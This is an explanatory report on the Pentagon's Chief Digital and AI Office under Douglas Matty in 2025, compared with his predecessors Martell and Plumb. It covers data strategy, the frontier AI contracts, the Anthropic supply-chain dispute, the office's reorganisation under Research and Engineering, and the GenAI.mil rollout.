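# Douglas Matty's priorities as the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer

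## The office and its first two chiefs, 2022 to January 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the US military's adoption of data, analytics and artificial intelligence. It opened in February 2022, and its chief is also called the CDAO. Craig Martell, a machine-learning specialist from the technology industry, held the post from June 2022 to April 2024. Radha Plumb, who had worked on applied statistics and then on defence acquisition, succeeded him and served until January 2025. Douglas Matty, a retired Army officer who had run the Army's AI centre, led the office from April to December 2025 under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

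Matty spoke about the job in public far less than either predecessor. He appeared at one congressional hearing, issued a few official statements and made some remarks at events. His aims are easiest to understand in the context of the office he inherited, since most of its powers, platforms and contracts dated from Martell's and Plumb's time.

### Origin and powers

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, ordered the merger in December 2021. It brought four bodies under one chief, as she set out in the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, founded in 2018, was responsible for moving AI from development into operational use. The Defense Digital Service was a team of software specialists whom the department sent to work on urgent problems. The Office of the Chief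 Data Officer worked to make data available across the department. Advana, a data and analytics platform, came from the comptroller's staff, who had started it for financial management.

The new chief reported directly to Hicks, a step up for AI in the Pentagon, since the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had started out under the chief information officer (CIO). Hicks later said she wanted an "empowered" chief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Under the office's charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), the chief reports to the secretary instead. But the Congressional Research Service describes the chief as reporting to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department moved the office under its Research and Engineering office.

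The CDAO had unusual powers for a staff office. It could see all of the department's data, write department-wide policy on data and AI, buy technology itself (an authority it inherited from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center), use special hiring rules and ask for waivers from regulations that got in its way. It could not give orders to the Army, Navy or Air Force. Under the charter, it had to send any policy that assigned work to a service's officials through that service's civilian secretary. It also had to coordinate with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on policy that assigned work to the combatant commanders, who are responsible for operations in a region or for a function such as transport. The chief could advise on technology budgets, but the CIO certified them.

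The office's budget also limited what its chief could do. In July 2024 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed Plumb for CSIS's *AI Transformation at the DOD* (2024). Allen put the office's research and development request for fiscal 2025 at around $650 million, in a department with a budget above $800 billion. Plumb replied that the services had most of the infrastructure and investment. So a CDAO chief who wanted the services to use something mostly had to build it, pay for the early users and hope that the rest would follow.

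Hicks also set out which work belonged to the CDAO and which to neighbouring offices. The Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022) left networks, cloud computing and cybersecurity with the CIO, and research up to early prototypes with the Research and Engineering office. The CDAO took over at the operational prototype stage. It also led policy on responsible AI, the Pentagon's term for its legal, ethical, technical and policy safeguards.

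These boundaries remained unclear in practice. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's …* (2024) drew on interviews with both offices and found that the CDAO and the CIO disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and so about which of them was responsible for it. More than 60 official documents still listed the four old bodies as their owners. The charter that should have settled such questions was due in June 2022 but did not take effect until 18 November 2024, four days after the inspector general's report and two months before the administration left office.

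### Four systems

Advana is the department-wide platform for data and analytics. It pulls data from the department's many systems into one store, which staff use to build dashboards and analyze spending, maintenance, personnel, medical care and other areas.

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is an effort, not a single product, to connect the data and command systems of all the services and of allies. It is meant to let a commander see what every kind of sensor has picked up and decide quickly. Plumb remembered the older method from Afghanistan, where staff entered numbers on one computer and then entered them again on another.

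Maven Smart System is software that Palantir built to combine sensor and intelligence data for command and targeting staff. The CDAO bought licences for it as part of CJADC2. The software shares its name with Project Maven, an AI effort that the Pentagon launched in 2017.

In December 2024 the CDAO gave the defence company Anduril a three-year, $100 million agreement to expand Edge Data Mesh (Maher, 2024, *CDAO awards Anduril $100M to scale Lattice-powered Edge Data Mesh*). The mesh's nodes share data and let software, including AI, run close to units at the far end of the network, where the link to a central system may be weak or absent. Anduril said that several services and combatant commands were already using it.

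### Martell: data before AI

Martell had led machine-learning teams at companies including LinkedIn, Dropbox and Lyft. Three days into the job, in June 2022, he said his priorities were to improve the experience of people who use the department's technology and to fit AI products more closely to combatant commanders' needs, according to GovCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Top Goals Include Improving User Experience, JADC2*. By September he expected his work to start with data. "I don't think most of my work here at DoD will be about AI," he told a conference, according to C4ISRNet's *Pentagon artificial intelligence official says real data to guide work* (2022).

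Martell explained his reasoning with a pyramid that had good data at the base, analytics in the middle and AI at the top. In the CDAO's *Statement for the Record* (2023), his written testimony to a House subcommittee that March, he made data quality the office's top priority and set seven tests for it: users had to be able to find the data, retrieve it, understand it, link it with other data, trust it, share a common representation of it and know that it was secure. His main example was the Advana platform, for which he reported more than 31,000 users, more than 390 connected data sources and over $11 billion saved through better auditing. The statement does not explain how the savings were calculated. In the following year's *Statement for the Record* (Martell, 2024), he told the same subcommittee that Advana had over 100,000 users.

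The Department of Defense made the pyramid policy in November 2023 with its *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy*. The strategy's declared goal was decision advantage, the Pentagon's phrase for understanding a situation and deciding faster and better than an opponent. At the launch, covered in MeriTalk's *Pentagon unveils new AI adoption strategy*, Martell said that without high-quality data AI was "a fool's errand". He added that the pyramid's order was logical rather than chronological, so work on AI could start before the data work was finished.

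The strategy also reflected the office's limited power to compel. Each service and agency had 60 days to name a lead office, and could then tailor the plan to its mission and the state of its data. Martell insisted that data be findable, accessible and shareable, but left the method to the services because their needs were "wildly different". The strategy leaned toward centralising only for AI development platforms, on the grounds that few people had the skill to make AI systems safe and reliable.

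To deliver software quickly, Martell preferred repeated trials to a grand design. From early 2023, the CDAO ran the Global Information Dominance Experiments roughly every 90 days, with military staff trying new software on working networks with live data. After the fourth event of that year, the Pentagon declared a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2, a first version that the Joint Staff and combatant commands could use to coordinate operations across regions. This is the strongest evidence that the CDAO delivered during his tenure, because the claim covered operators' use of the software as well as whether it worked.

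A smaller warfighting project, Smart Sensor, put AI on the MQ-9 Reaper drone so it could identify objects itself and send back less video. Martell's team took it to the Indo-Pacific and retrained it to work at sea instead of on land. He admitted that some objectives still needed work, and expected the Marine Corps to have a first operational version in late 2025. Buying technology went more slowly than experimenting with it. A new online marketplace for small technology companies drew 419 submissions in 2023. The office judged 119 of them fit for a contract, and 13 awards followed.

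His test for safety was "justified confidence", meaning that users should know from evidence when a system works and when it does not. In SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*, he gave the example of his car. He trusted the adaptive cruise control and used it, but he thought the lane-keeping was terrible and left it off. The office built software for testing whether AI models were robust, could resist attack and made sense to their users. It also published a Responsible AI Toolkit for checking projects against the Pentagon's ethical principles, but its use was voluntary.

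He applied the same standard to generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, and thought it fell short. Commercial language models were "definitely not constrained to tell the truth", he said in that interview, "so I am skeptical." He could imagine low-risk uses, such as first drafts of text or computer code, where a person would check the result. Hicks had set up Task Force Lima under the CDAO on 10 August 2023 to work out where the technology could help and what protection it needed, in the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence …* (2023). By that autumn it was studying more than 160 possible uses. *Pentagon debuts new data and AI strategy after Biden's executive order* (Robertson and Demarest, 2023) noted that commercial models did not yet meet the department's standards, although parts of the department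 were already trying their own models. In March 2024 Martell told Congress about a workshop with industry and a "maturity model" for judging language models, still in development, but listed no fielded product from the task force.

### Plumb: infrastructure and ways to buy

Plumb's first stated aim was consolidation. In a May 2024 speech, she said the office had to "mature, institutionalize and sustain our gains" (Clark, 2024, *DOD's AI Chief Aims to Build on Long Strides in Delivering Capabilities*). In the CSIS interview that July, she argued that private companies were producing the most advanced AI, with far more capital than the government could match, so the Pentagon's task was to adopt their products and get them working. To do that, she said, it needed usable data, "AI scaffolding" and faster ways to buy.

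Martell had used the word "scaffolding" in his 2023 testimony, but Plumb made it central. She used it to mean a place to develop AI with enough computing power, data labelled for training models, and tools for testing and managing risk. Allen's figures for fiscal 2025 were $150 million for scaffolding and $198 million for related foundations, which included SUNet, an environment where companies could try their software on unclassified Pentagon data. Plumb called this seed money. The CDAO would take one use, autonomous systems, from data to fielding, learn from it, and share the cost of expansion with the services.

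Her main idea about data was that the government should own it. The department had tended to buy digital tools whole, choosing an attractive user interface and accepting whatever data system came with it. Open DAGIR (Open Data and Applications Government-owned Interoperable Repositories) split the purchase into parts. Large contracts would cover the underlying data infrastructure. Department-wide licences would cover applications in heavy demand, much as an employer buys Word or Excel for everyone. New ideas would enter through small prototype deals, and those that worked could move up to a licence. *Department Lead for Data, Analytics and AI Adoption Announces Additional Open DAGIR Acquisition* (2024), the CDAO's announcement of the Edge Data Mesh award, said the government would keep its data and the companies their intellectual property.

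Plumb had applied the approach to a Palantir contract for command and control, and intended to use it again when reopening the Advana contract to competition. She said Advana was "a victim of its own success", with more demand than its original build could handle. She also said its number of users had grown a hundredfold over two years, but Martell's figures show that it roughly tripled in one year.

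She was more willing than Martell to talk about ending projects. She told CSIS that some projects should end before they reached wide use, and that some software needed funding for only three to five years, until something better replaced it. In her first month, she had each director sort their work into what they had to finish, what could go slower and what could pause. She kept the 90-day warfighting experiments, by then mainly with Indo-Pacific Command, and described the method as seating a software engineer, a data scientist and a military operator side by side. The CDAO also provided digital support to Replicator, the Pentagon's programme for fielding autonomous systems quickly.

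She described safeguards as part of getting AI systems fielded. The Responsible AI Toolkit turned principles into checks that a team could run on a particular application, and she wanted the CDAO's test environment to produce records that the Pentagon's independent testers could use in their reviews. She saw her office's job on generative AI as setting limits within which others could experiment. "We want people to take some risks," she said, and she thought some trials should fail.

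Task Force Lima finished its work under her, having examined hundreds of tasks. The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) supported part of Martell's caution. It found that false outputs, weak explainability, security holes and immature testing methods all limited where the department could safely use the technology, and that even the most advanced pilots were short of computing power. It recommended that the department keep running pilots, buy commercial models where those were good enough, and offer staff secure in-house tools so that they would not paste sensitive material into public ones.

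On 11 December 2024 Plumb closed the task force, which she said had done its work in 12 months instead of the planned 18, and opened the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to carry out its recommendations. The cell had $100 million, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches new generative AI 'cell' with $100M for pilots, experiments* (2024) set out:

| Purpose | Sum |
|---|---|
| Grants to small and non-traditional companies | $40 million |
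| Four pilots of the most advanced models, two for front-line operations and two for office work | $35 million |
| Test environments run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | $20 million |
| Generative AI in the 90-day experiments | $5 million |

Plumb would not give a date for wide deployment, which she said depended on how the technology performed. She started the cell about six weeks before the change of administration. The pilots could begin at once, but the grants were due in mid-January and two of the four test environments by the summer of 2025, so most of the results would come under another chief.

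Plumb left in January 2025, when the Biden administration ended. Her deputy, Margie Palmieri, ran the office until Matty took over in April.

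## Matty's appointment and the priorities he stated, April to June 2025

On Friday 18 April 2025, Palmieri emailed senior officials that Matty would take over the following Monday. The office had gone three months without a permanent chief, and people inside and outside the Pentagon were wondering about its future. DefenseScoop's *Former Army AI leader tapped as Pentagon’s next CDAO* quoted her email, which said that filling the post so early in the administration would help the department "better accelerate and scale the adoption of data, analytics, and AI" in line with Hegseth's priorities. ExecutiveGov (2025) reported that the office described Matty's task similarly on LinkedIn, as speeding up the adoption of AI, analytics and data to gain decision advantage. Both descriptions came from the office rather than from Matty, and the CDAO had already spoken of accelerating and scaling in its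 2023 statement to Congress.

Hegseth's priorities for this work were mostly to buy software faster and spend less. Katie Arrington, who was performing the duties of CIO, described two of his memos in her written testimony to Congress, *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence Posture of Department of Defense* (2025). On 6 March he ordered the department to use the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of purchasing rules modelled on the short release cycles of commercial software, along with more flexible kinds of contract. On 10 April he told the department to cut wasteful spending, and Arrington's office was responding by looking for duplicate services and contracts to eliminate. As she described them, neither memo set a goal for AI or specified what the new AI chief should build.

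### An Army analyst

Matty had spent 30 years as an Army officer, first in air defence artillery and then in operations research, which applies mathematics to military choices such as where to place a limited number of launchers. Both specialities are relevant to the job. Air defence crews have to combine reports from several sensors and decide very quickly whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, a small version of the problem CJADC2 is meant to solve. Operations researchers learn to assess whether a new tool improves a decision enough to justify its cost.

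He also knew how large military organisations work. His doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was in engineering systems and focused on how to design and run a whole enterprise, according to Constellation Research's biographical page, *Douglas Matty*. He had served in the Army's business transformation office, on the Joint Staff, at the US forces' headquarters in Iraq and at Cyber Command, where, according to MeriTalk, he was a deputy director for developing new capabilities.

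Matty's most relevant experience was at the Army's AI Integration Center, which he founded and led from 2020 to 2022. The centre developed and coordinated AI for the whole Army, including equipment and staff training. It also supported the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, one of the four bodies that became the CDAO. Neither Martell nor Plumb had run a military service's AI organisation. Matty came to the CDAO from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, where his work included AI for contested logistics, which means supplying forces under attack.

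### The plan he gave Congress

On 8 May 2025, less than three weeks into the job, Matty testified with Arrington before the House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation. The official online record, the Department of Defense's *DOD Officials Discuss IT and AI Posture With House Committee* (2025), is a 66-minute video without a transcript, so most of this account of the hearing relies on a summary by Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter on technology policy in Congress. The newsletter quotes only Arrington and a subcommittee member at any length. It paraphrases Matty throughout, so it is a reasonable guide to the topics he covered but a poor guide to his wording.

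In this account, Matty set out a strategy to enable, accelerate and scale digital capabilities through recruitment, common standards and investment in infrastructure. He wanted to work with CIOs, industry and research organisations to overcome obstacles to deploying new tools. He ended by calling data and AI essential to readiness and deterrence, and he promised to be transparent with Congress.

The three verbs describe different jobs for the office. Enabling means supplying what others need before they can build anything, such as usable data, computing power and somewhere to test. That commits the CDAO to paying for these resources and trusting the military services to build with them. Enabling was already part of the office's mission, which the CDAO had described to Congress in 2024 as providing infrastructure, removing barriers and scaling proven tools.

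Matty could not accelerate software delivery alone, because much of the delay lay outside his control. Before software can run on a Pentagon network, an official has to accept its security risks and grant an "authority to operate". Rep. Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said at the start that he wanted to hear about reforms to that process. The CIO was responsible for cybersecurity. Arrington wrote that the existing way of managing risk was too slow and that the department should replace it with continuous monitoring by AI. Her office had begun a 90-day sprint to design a faster route for approving software. She named three other offices taking part, but not the CDAO. Matty's emphasis on partnership with CIOs makes sense, since he could not speed up approvals without them.

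Scaling means taking a tool that works for one unit and making it work for many. Common standards matter most here because they reduce the number of connections needed between systems. If 20 systems all have to exchange data, linking each pair takes 190 connections (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and adding another system takes 20 more. If they all use one common format, each system, including any new one, needs only one connection to it. But somebody has to choose the format, and the owners of the 20 systems have to pay to change them, so scaling was largely a job of persuasion for the CDAO.

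Recruitment supports all three aims, because people have to clean the data, run the infrastructure and help units adapt a tool to their own work. The newsletter does not report how many people Matty wanted to hire or for which jobs.

It also doesn't report a deadline, a budget or a measure of success for any other part of the plan. Arrington's written testimony for the same hearing sets specific deadlines for her own programs. All Pentagon systems had to connect to an approved service for verifying users' identities by the last quarter of fiscal 2026. By the end of fiscal 2027, every component had to reach a set level of "zero trust" security, in which a network keeps checking users and devices that are already inside it. She also reported that the department had retired 115 business systems in fiscal 2024 and another 36 so far in fiscal 2025.

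The comparison is somewhat unfair to Matty, because a summary loses detail. The newsletter's account of Arrington's testimony leaves out all her deadlines too. Her written passages on AI are also much vaguer than the rest of her written testimony. She reported that the CIO had issued guidelines on AI's cybersecurity risks the previous summer, and she promised to keep developing consistent security standards but gave no date. The CIO and the CDAO were leading that work jointly, with the CIO contributing cybersecurity expertise and the CDAO its knowledge of AI. In spring 2025 the department seems to have had firmer plans for staff logins than for staff use of AI, and Matty, who had just arrived, would have had few specific plans to cite.

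### Data, contracts and research

The subcommittee's chairman, Rep. Don Bacon, asked how the CDAO was managing CJADC2 and where the effort was going. Matty credited an agile, collaborative approach with combining separate data sources so the services could make decisions jointly, and said the effort was on a successful path under his office. Nimitz Tech reports no figures to support these claims, such as how many sources the office had combined or how much faster commanders were making decisions.

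Joining data sources depends partly on format and partly on permission. A Navy officer who wants to see an Army radar track needs software that can read it, and the Army's system has to identify the officer and check what they are allowed to see. Arrington called this identity work foundational to CJADC2. The Pentagon had built a hub for it on its unclassified network. The Army joined the hub in February 2025, but the Navy had still not joined by the time of the hearing. The Navy's absence does not contradict Matty, since CJADC2 also runs on other networks, but it shows that much of the effort's success depended on work his office did not control.

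Rep. Rich McCormick asked how the Pentagon could speed up AI contracting to keep pace with authoritarian states. Matty replied that the CDAO worked with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military. He said the DIU concentrated on speed, while the CDAO made sure the architecture could scale without fixed bottlenecks.

An architecture in this sense is a set of decisions about how the parts of a system connect. For example, a base might quickly buy drone-tracking software that stores its tracks in the vendor's own format. The base would be satisfied within months, but a year later a regional command might want to combine those tracks with data from ten other bases and have to pay the vendor to translate them. Agreeing on an architecture in advance would have avoided that cost but caused some delay to the first purchase.

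The two aims can conflict, and Matty, at least in his answer as reported, did not say who decides when they do. McCormick had asked how contracting would get faster, but the answer was clearer about who does what. Matty also assigned speed to the DIU, although acceleration was one of his own three aims. In practice the division was less clear, because the CDAO had its own quick ways to buy, set up under Martell and Plumb.

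Rep. George Whitesides asked how the department finds uses for AI in fields as different as sonar and cybersecurity. Matty said that officials start from strategy and work down to the tasks it requires, while operators report gaps in their capabilities and the department looks for AI that might close them. For example, a strategy that emphasizes tracking submarines would lead planners to look for better sonar detection. Sonar operators might report that they spend most of their time ruling out whales and fishing boats, which would require a different tool.

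Each method has a weakness when used alone. Strategists may order tools that nobody at sea wants, and operators tend to ask for improvements to their current work. Using both is sensible but produces more proposed projects than a small office can fund, and the newsletter does not include a rule for choosing among them.

Khanna asked how MIT had shaped Matty and why such institutions matter to AI. Matty said his training there had helped him scale applied research, and that partnerships with universities were vital for connecting basic research with defence projects. Khanna then asked for the reasoning behind cuts to National Science Foundation money for universities like MIT. Matty answered that investment should be balanced across universities, industry and federally funded research centres, which are independent bodies that do long-term work for the government. He appears to have neither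 defended nor criticised the cuts. They were not his decision, and as an administration official he had little room to say more.

### AI at echelon

Rep. Jeff Crank asked Matty how AI could work quickly in places where an enemy is disrupting communications. Matty said the department's priority was "AI at echelon". An echelon is a level of command, such as a battalion, brigade or corps. He wanted autonomy that could be scaled to each level and would keep working at the edge of the network when a unit was cut off from the central systems.

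An invented case shows what this requires. An air defence battery loses its link to headquarters because the enemy is jamming its radios, and small aircraft are approaching. The crew want software to sort the objects on their radar and cameras into hostile drones, friendly aircraft and birds. They can only use what they already have:

- **Data.** The battery needs maps, the latest routes and identification codes of friendly aircraft, and descriptions of the drones that the enemy is known to fly.
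- **A model.** The trained software has to sit on the battery's own machines, in a version that suits its sensors.
- **Computing.** The battery needs processors, memory and enough electricity to run them on the move.

The last two limit each other. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. If each number occupies one byte, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 8 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop can hold. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 400 gigabytes and needs a large server. The battery will therefore have a smaller and more specialised model than a corps headquarters, which can use a larger one to compare reports from the whole region. The phrase refers to matching the tool to the level of command in this way.

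The battery's information also starts going out of date as soon as the link fails. If headquarters reroutes a friendly aircraft an hour later, the software may mark it as unknown or even hostile. If the enemy brings in a new type of drone, nobody can send the battery an updated model. When the link returns, the battery and headquarters have to reconcile different records of what happened.

A serious plan for AI at echelon would therefore specify how long a unit should be able to work alone, and how far the software's accuracy may fall before the crew should stop relying on it. Nimitz Tech does not report Matty specifying either, but Plumb's office had paid to expand Edge Data Mesh for this kind of use. Arrington wrote that the department was also putting more computing power near the front to reduce delay and keep systems working through disruption.

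### Speed and the law of war

Rep. Eugene Vindman raised the main risk when he asked how the department was striking "a balance between the speed of making decisions and our obligations" under the law of war. That law requires commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. Both judgements take time, and much of the reason for using AI is to save time.

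Matty answered by citing the department's responsible AI framework, which he described as a combination of legal, ethical, technical and policy safeguards, and by pointing to international cooperation through what the newsletter calls a 16-nation AI council. He had inherited the framework. In the newsletter's summary, he names no decision that AI may not make, no test that a system must pass before a unit can use it and no person who must approve an attack. Martell had at least told users to ask for evidence, as part of the standard of justified confidence. The newsletter records no equivalent from Matty, though he may have gone further in the room.

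The gap matters most for units that are cut off. The newsletter describes the department's aim as AI at the edge of the network with continued oversight. The imaginary battery cannot call a lawyer or a senior commander once its radios fail, so its superiors have to decide beforehand which targets the software may suggest, which of those the crew may attack without asking, and when the crew must hold fire because the data is too old. Matty spoke about autonomy for disconnected units and about safeguards in the same short hearing, but the published summary does not connect the two.

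The council he mentioned appears to be the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum founded in 2020. On 25 June the CDAO hosted the forum's eleventh meeting, on moving from identifying uses for AI to having an effect with them, and Matty gave the opening remarks. The office published two sentences of his remarks, which are among the few public statements from these months in his own words. He told the members that AI in defence had already arrived, and that all they had left to settle was how "quickly, responsibly, collaboratively, and strategically" to take it up.

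Matty listed responsibility as one of four qualities of AI adoption, and he treated the adoption itself as settled. Opening remarks are no place for technical detail, and he may have said more that the office did not publish. But the forum is also a modest safeguard. According to CDAO (2025), its 16 members, which the office calls "defense institutions" rather than nations, meet to exchange good practice on matters such as ethics, data and staff training. A defence ministry with a good way of testing AI could teach it to the other members, but the office does not describe the forum as having any power to stop a member from using a system that had failed the test.

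## What the office did under Matty and what followed, May 2025 to November 2026

On 14 July 2025, less than three weeks after Matty spoke to the partner forum, his office announced contracts with four frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced general-purpose models. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI could each receive up to $200 million. Only three of the contracts were new, because OpenAI had won its contract in June, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*.

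The four contracts had a combined ceiling of $800 million, which the office would reach only if it took up every option, and it had no obligation to do so. Even $800 million would have made the Pentagon a minor customer, since OpenAI alone had just reported annualised revenue of $10 billion.

### The frontier AI awards

The office wanted the companies to develop agentic AI, which uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. Breaking Defense gave the example of planning a holiday, where generative AI can suggest hotels while an agent can book them with your credit card. In a headquarters, an agent might look up fuel stocks in several databases, work out which unit will run short and draft the resupply order.

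The July announcement contains one of Matty's few published statements as chief. He said that putting commercial products into "an integrated capabilities approach" would speed up the use of advanced AI in joint mission essential tasks, the tasks a command must be able to do to carry out its mission (CDAO, 2025). He also mentioned intelligence, business and enterprise systems. "Integrated" fits his answer in May about architecture, but he did not say which systems the models would connect to or which task would come first.

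The office, rather than Matty, described its approach as "commercial-first". Plumb had argued for much the same thing a year earlier. Staff could already use commercial models in two ways. The combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the secretary's office had an Army workspace that ran on software from Ask Sage and offered a choice of models. Everyone else had to use models built into Advana, Maven Smart System and the Edge Data Mesh nodes, where they could apply AI to data already in those systems. The new contracts added the companies' own engineers, who would build tools for military work.

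The public learned little about those tools until September 2026, when Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published more than 400 pages obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, many of them heavily redacted. The companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to warfighting and automated decision-making. Biddle reports that these prototypes became the basis of the AI tools on the department's classified networks. If so, the awards had a lasting effect, regardless of how much the office spent on them.

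The four companies have since fared very differently. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, a website the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to give its whole workforce access to commercial AI. Hegseth said in January 2026 that xAI's Grok would join it that month, but Grok did not arrive until 31 August, together with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that all three were cleared for sensitive but unclassified data.

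Anthropic's Claude never joined them. The company wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Early in 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. By then the military depended heavily on Claude for classified work; the four contracts signed in the summer of 2025 had evidently not given the classified networks four usable suppliers. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that about 90% of that work had moved to other companies' models, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. He said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI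 workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Anthropic sued, and the courts have split. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge thought that a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly is not the kind of risk the law covers. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The court had not answered by 20 November,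 but Morse expected the full court to take the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

### Staff losses

Matty inherited an office that was already losing people. The day before he testified in May 2025, DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* reported that current and former officials described a continuing "exodus". The leader of the 90-day warfighting experiments had left, as had the deputies for mission analytics and for advanced command and control, and the director of the Defense Digital Service with her team. The office had not publicly named replacements for them, or for the heads of Advana and algorithmic warfare.

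One official said the organisation was "clearly in crisis", with people leaving through the administration's workforce cuts "or simply by choice". Several officials said leaders were considering merging it with other bodies, including the Defense Innovation Unit. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had been phoning current and former employees to ask about the office's leadership and culture.

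A defence official said that many of the changes matched people to the organisation's functions, and that the departures showed how good the staff were, since private companies wanted them. The office would not say how many had left. The official said the department had approved about 22,000 resignations in the first round of its deferred resignation programme, a figure that covers the whole Pentagon.

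Neither side denied that people were leaving, but they disagreed about how much it mattered. The list of vacancies supports the critics, because the leaders who left had run some of the CDAO's main work on data and command systems. Matty's responsibility is harder to judge, because the cuts came from above him and DefenseScoop did not link any departure to a decision of his.

The office also closed its chief technology officer's directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of 'efficiencies'* found the change in budget documents for fiscal 2026. An official said the closure had "minimal mission impact" because each of the other directorates had its own technical staff, but declined to say where the people, duties and money had gone. Without that information, outsiders cannot check the claim.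 The engineers may have moved to other directorates, or the office may have lost much of its ability to build and test software itself.

Margie Palmieri, the deputy who had been at the office almost from the start, announced that she would leave in August. DefenseScoop's *Longtime CDAO deputy Margie Palmieri poised to depart defense AI hub* reported that the new leadership had "yet to publicly reveal its vision for the future". Matty's testimony in May had apparently not made that vision clear.

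### Under the Research and Engineering office

On 14 August 2025 the deputy secretary of defense moved the CDAO under the Research and Engineering office, effective immediately. Matty kept his title, but he now worked for Michael, who had joined the Pentagon in May.

The office gave the official reasons for the move six days later (CDAO, 2025). It said the department wanted to become an "AI-first enterprise" that adopts commercial AI quickly, uses its data for operational advantage and discovers new ways to fight. It also said the move would speed up this change and carry out the White House's AI Action Plan, but it did not explain why placing the AI chief one level lower would make the change faster.

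Two former Pentagon officials expected the opposite. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) called the move a demotion. They argued that putting AI in a research office signals to the military that the technology isn't ready for use. They also expected delays, because the CDAO's policies and budgets would now have to go through another office's normal process. The Pentagon had made the CDAO the equal of the Research and Engineering office so that prototypes would stop stalling before they reached users.

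Their main example was CJADC2, which they said the CDAO had taken from widespread criticism to a minimum viable capability in 18 months, and to global use six months later. Plumb was defending her own record, but the worry about research makes sense even without this example. Hicks had drawn a line between research and operational use in 2022, and the August order put both under the head of research. That could make it easier to hand projects over, or it could pull the CDAO back towards experiments.

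Officials had told reporters that the change would add no layers of review. Andrew Mapes, who became Matty's principal deputy, argued for it more fully in May 2026 in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He said the office no longer had to run its own business administration and could concentrate on delivering tools, and he thought the move had made AI more prominent. Michael had cut the Pentagon's list of critical technology areas from 14 to six but kept applied AI on it, and had brought other innovation bodies, including the Defense Innovation Unit, under his control.

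Mapes was defending his own chain of command, and saving on administration is a modest benefit. The rapid uptake of GenAI.mil, which opened less than four months after the order, is stronger evidence for his side. By September 2026, 1.7 million people had used it, compared with roughly 80,000 users of generative AI across the department in early 2025. These usage figures come from one of Michael's deputies, who gave them at a conference covered in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). For office work, at least, the slowdown that Plumb and Horowitz feared did not happen. The reorganisation may deserve only part of the credit, since Hegseth was pressing for adoption and the companies' models were improving quickly.

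### GenAI.mil and Matty's departure

On 8 December 2025 Michael, rather than Matty, described the new plan to reporters. He said he would send commercial AI "directly to some portion, if not all, of the 3 million users" within days or weeks. They would use it for office work, intelligence analysis (the Pentagon collects far more satellite data than its analysts can examine) and warfighting, by which he meant logistics, planning and simulation. *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale* (Vincent, 2025) noted that he did not explain how the July contracts would support any of this. So it is unclear how much Matty's contracts contributed to GenAI.mil, although its first model came from one of the four companies that received them.

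The site opened the next day. A week later, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* reported that Matty was leaving to work on Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile shield for the United States. He had been in the job for about eight months. The article gave no reason for the move and included no comment from him. The new post suited his early career in air defence, and Golden Dome was a high priority for the administration, so the transfer may not have been a punishment.

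When DefenseScoop asked about Matty's status and the office's future, Michael said the office had once had "some excitement around it" and great engineers, but that many of the good ones left because "it wasn't moving to capability". He did not name Matty, and he said he knew the period before May 2025 only from the outside.

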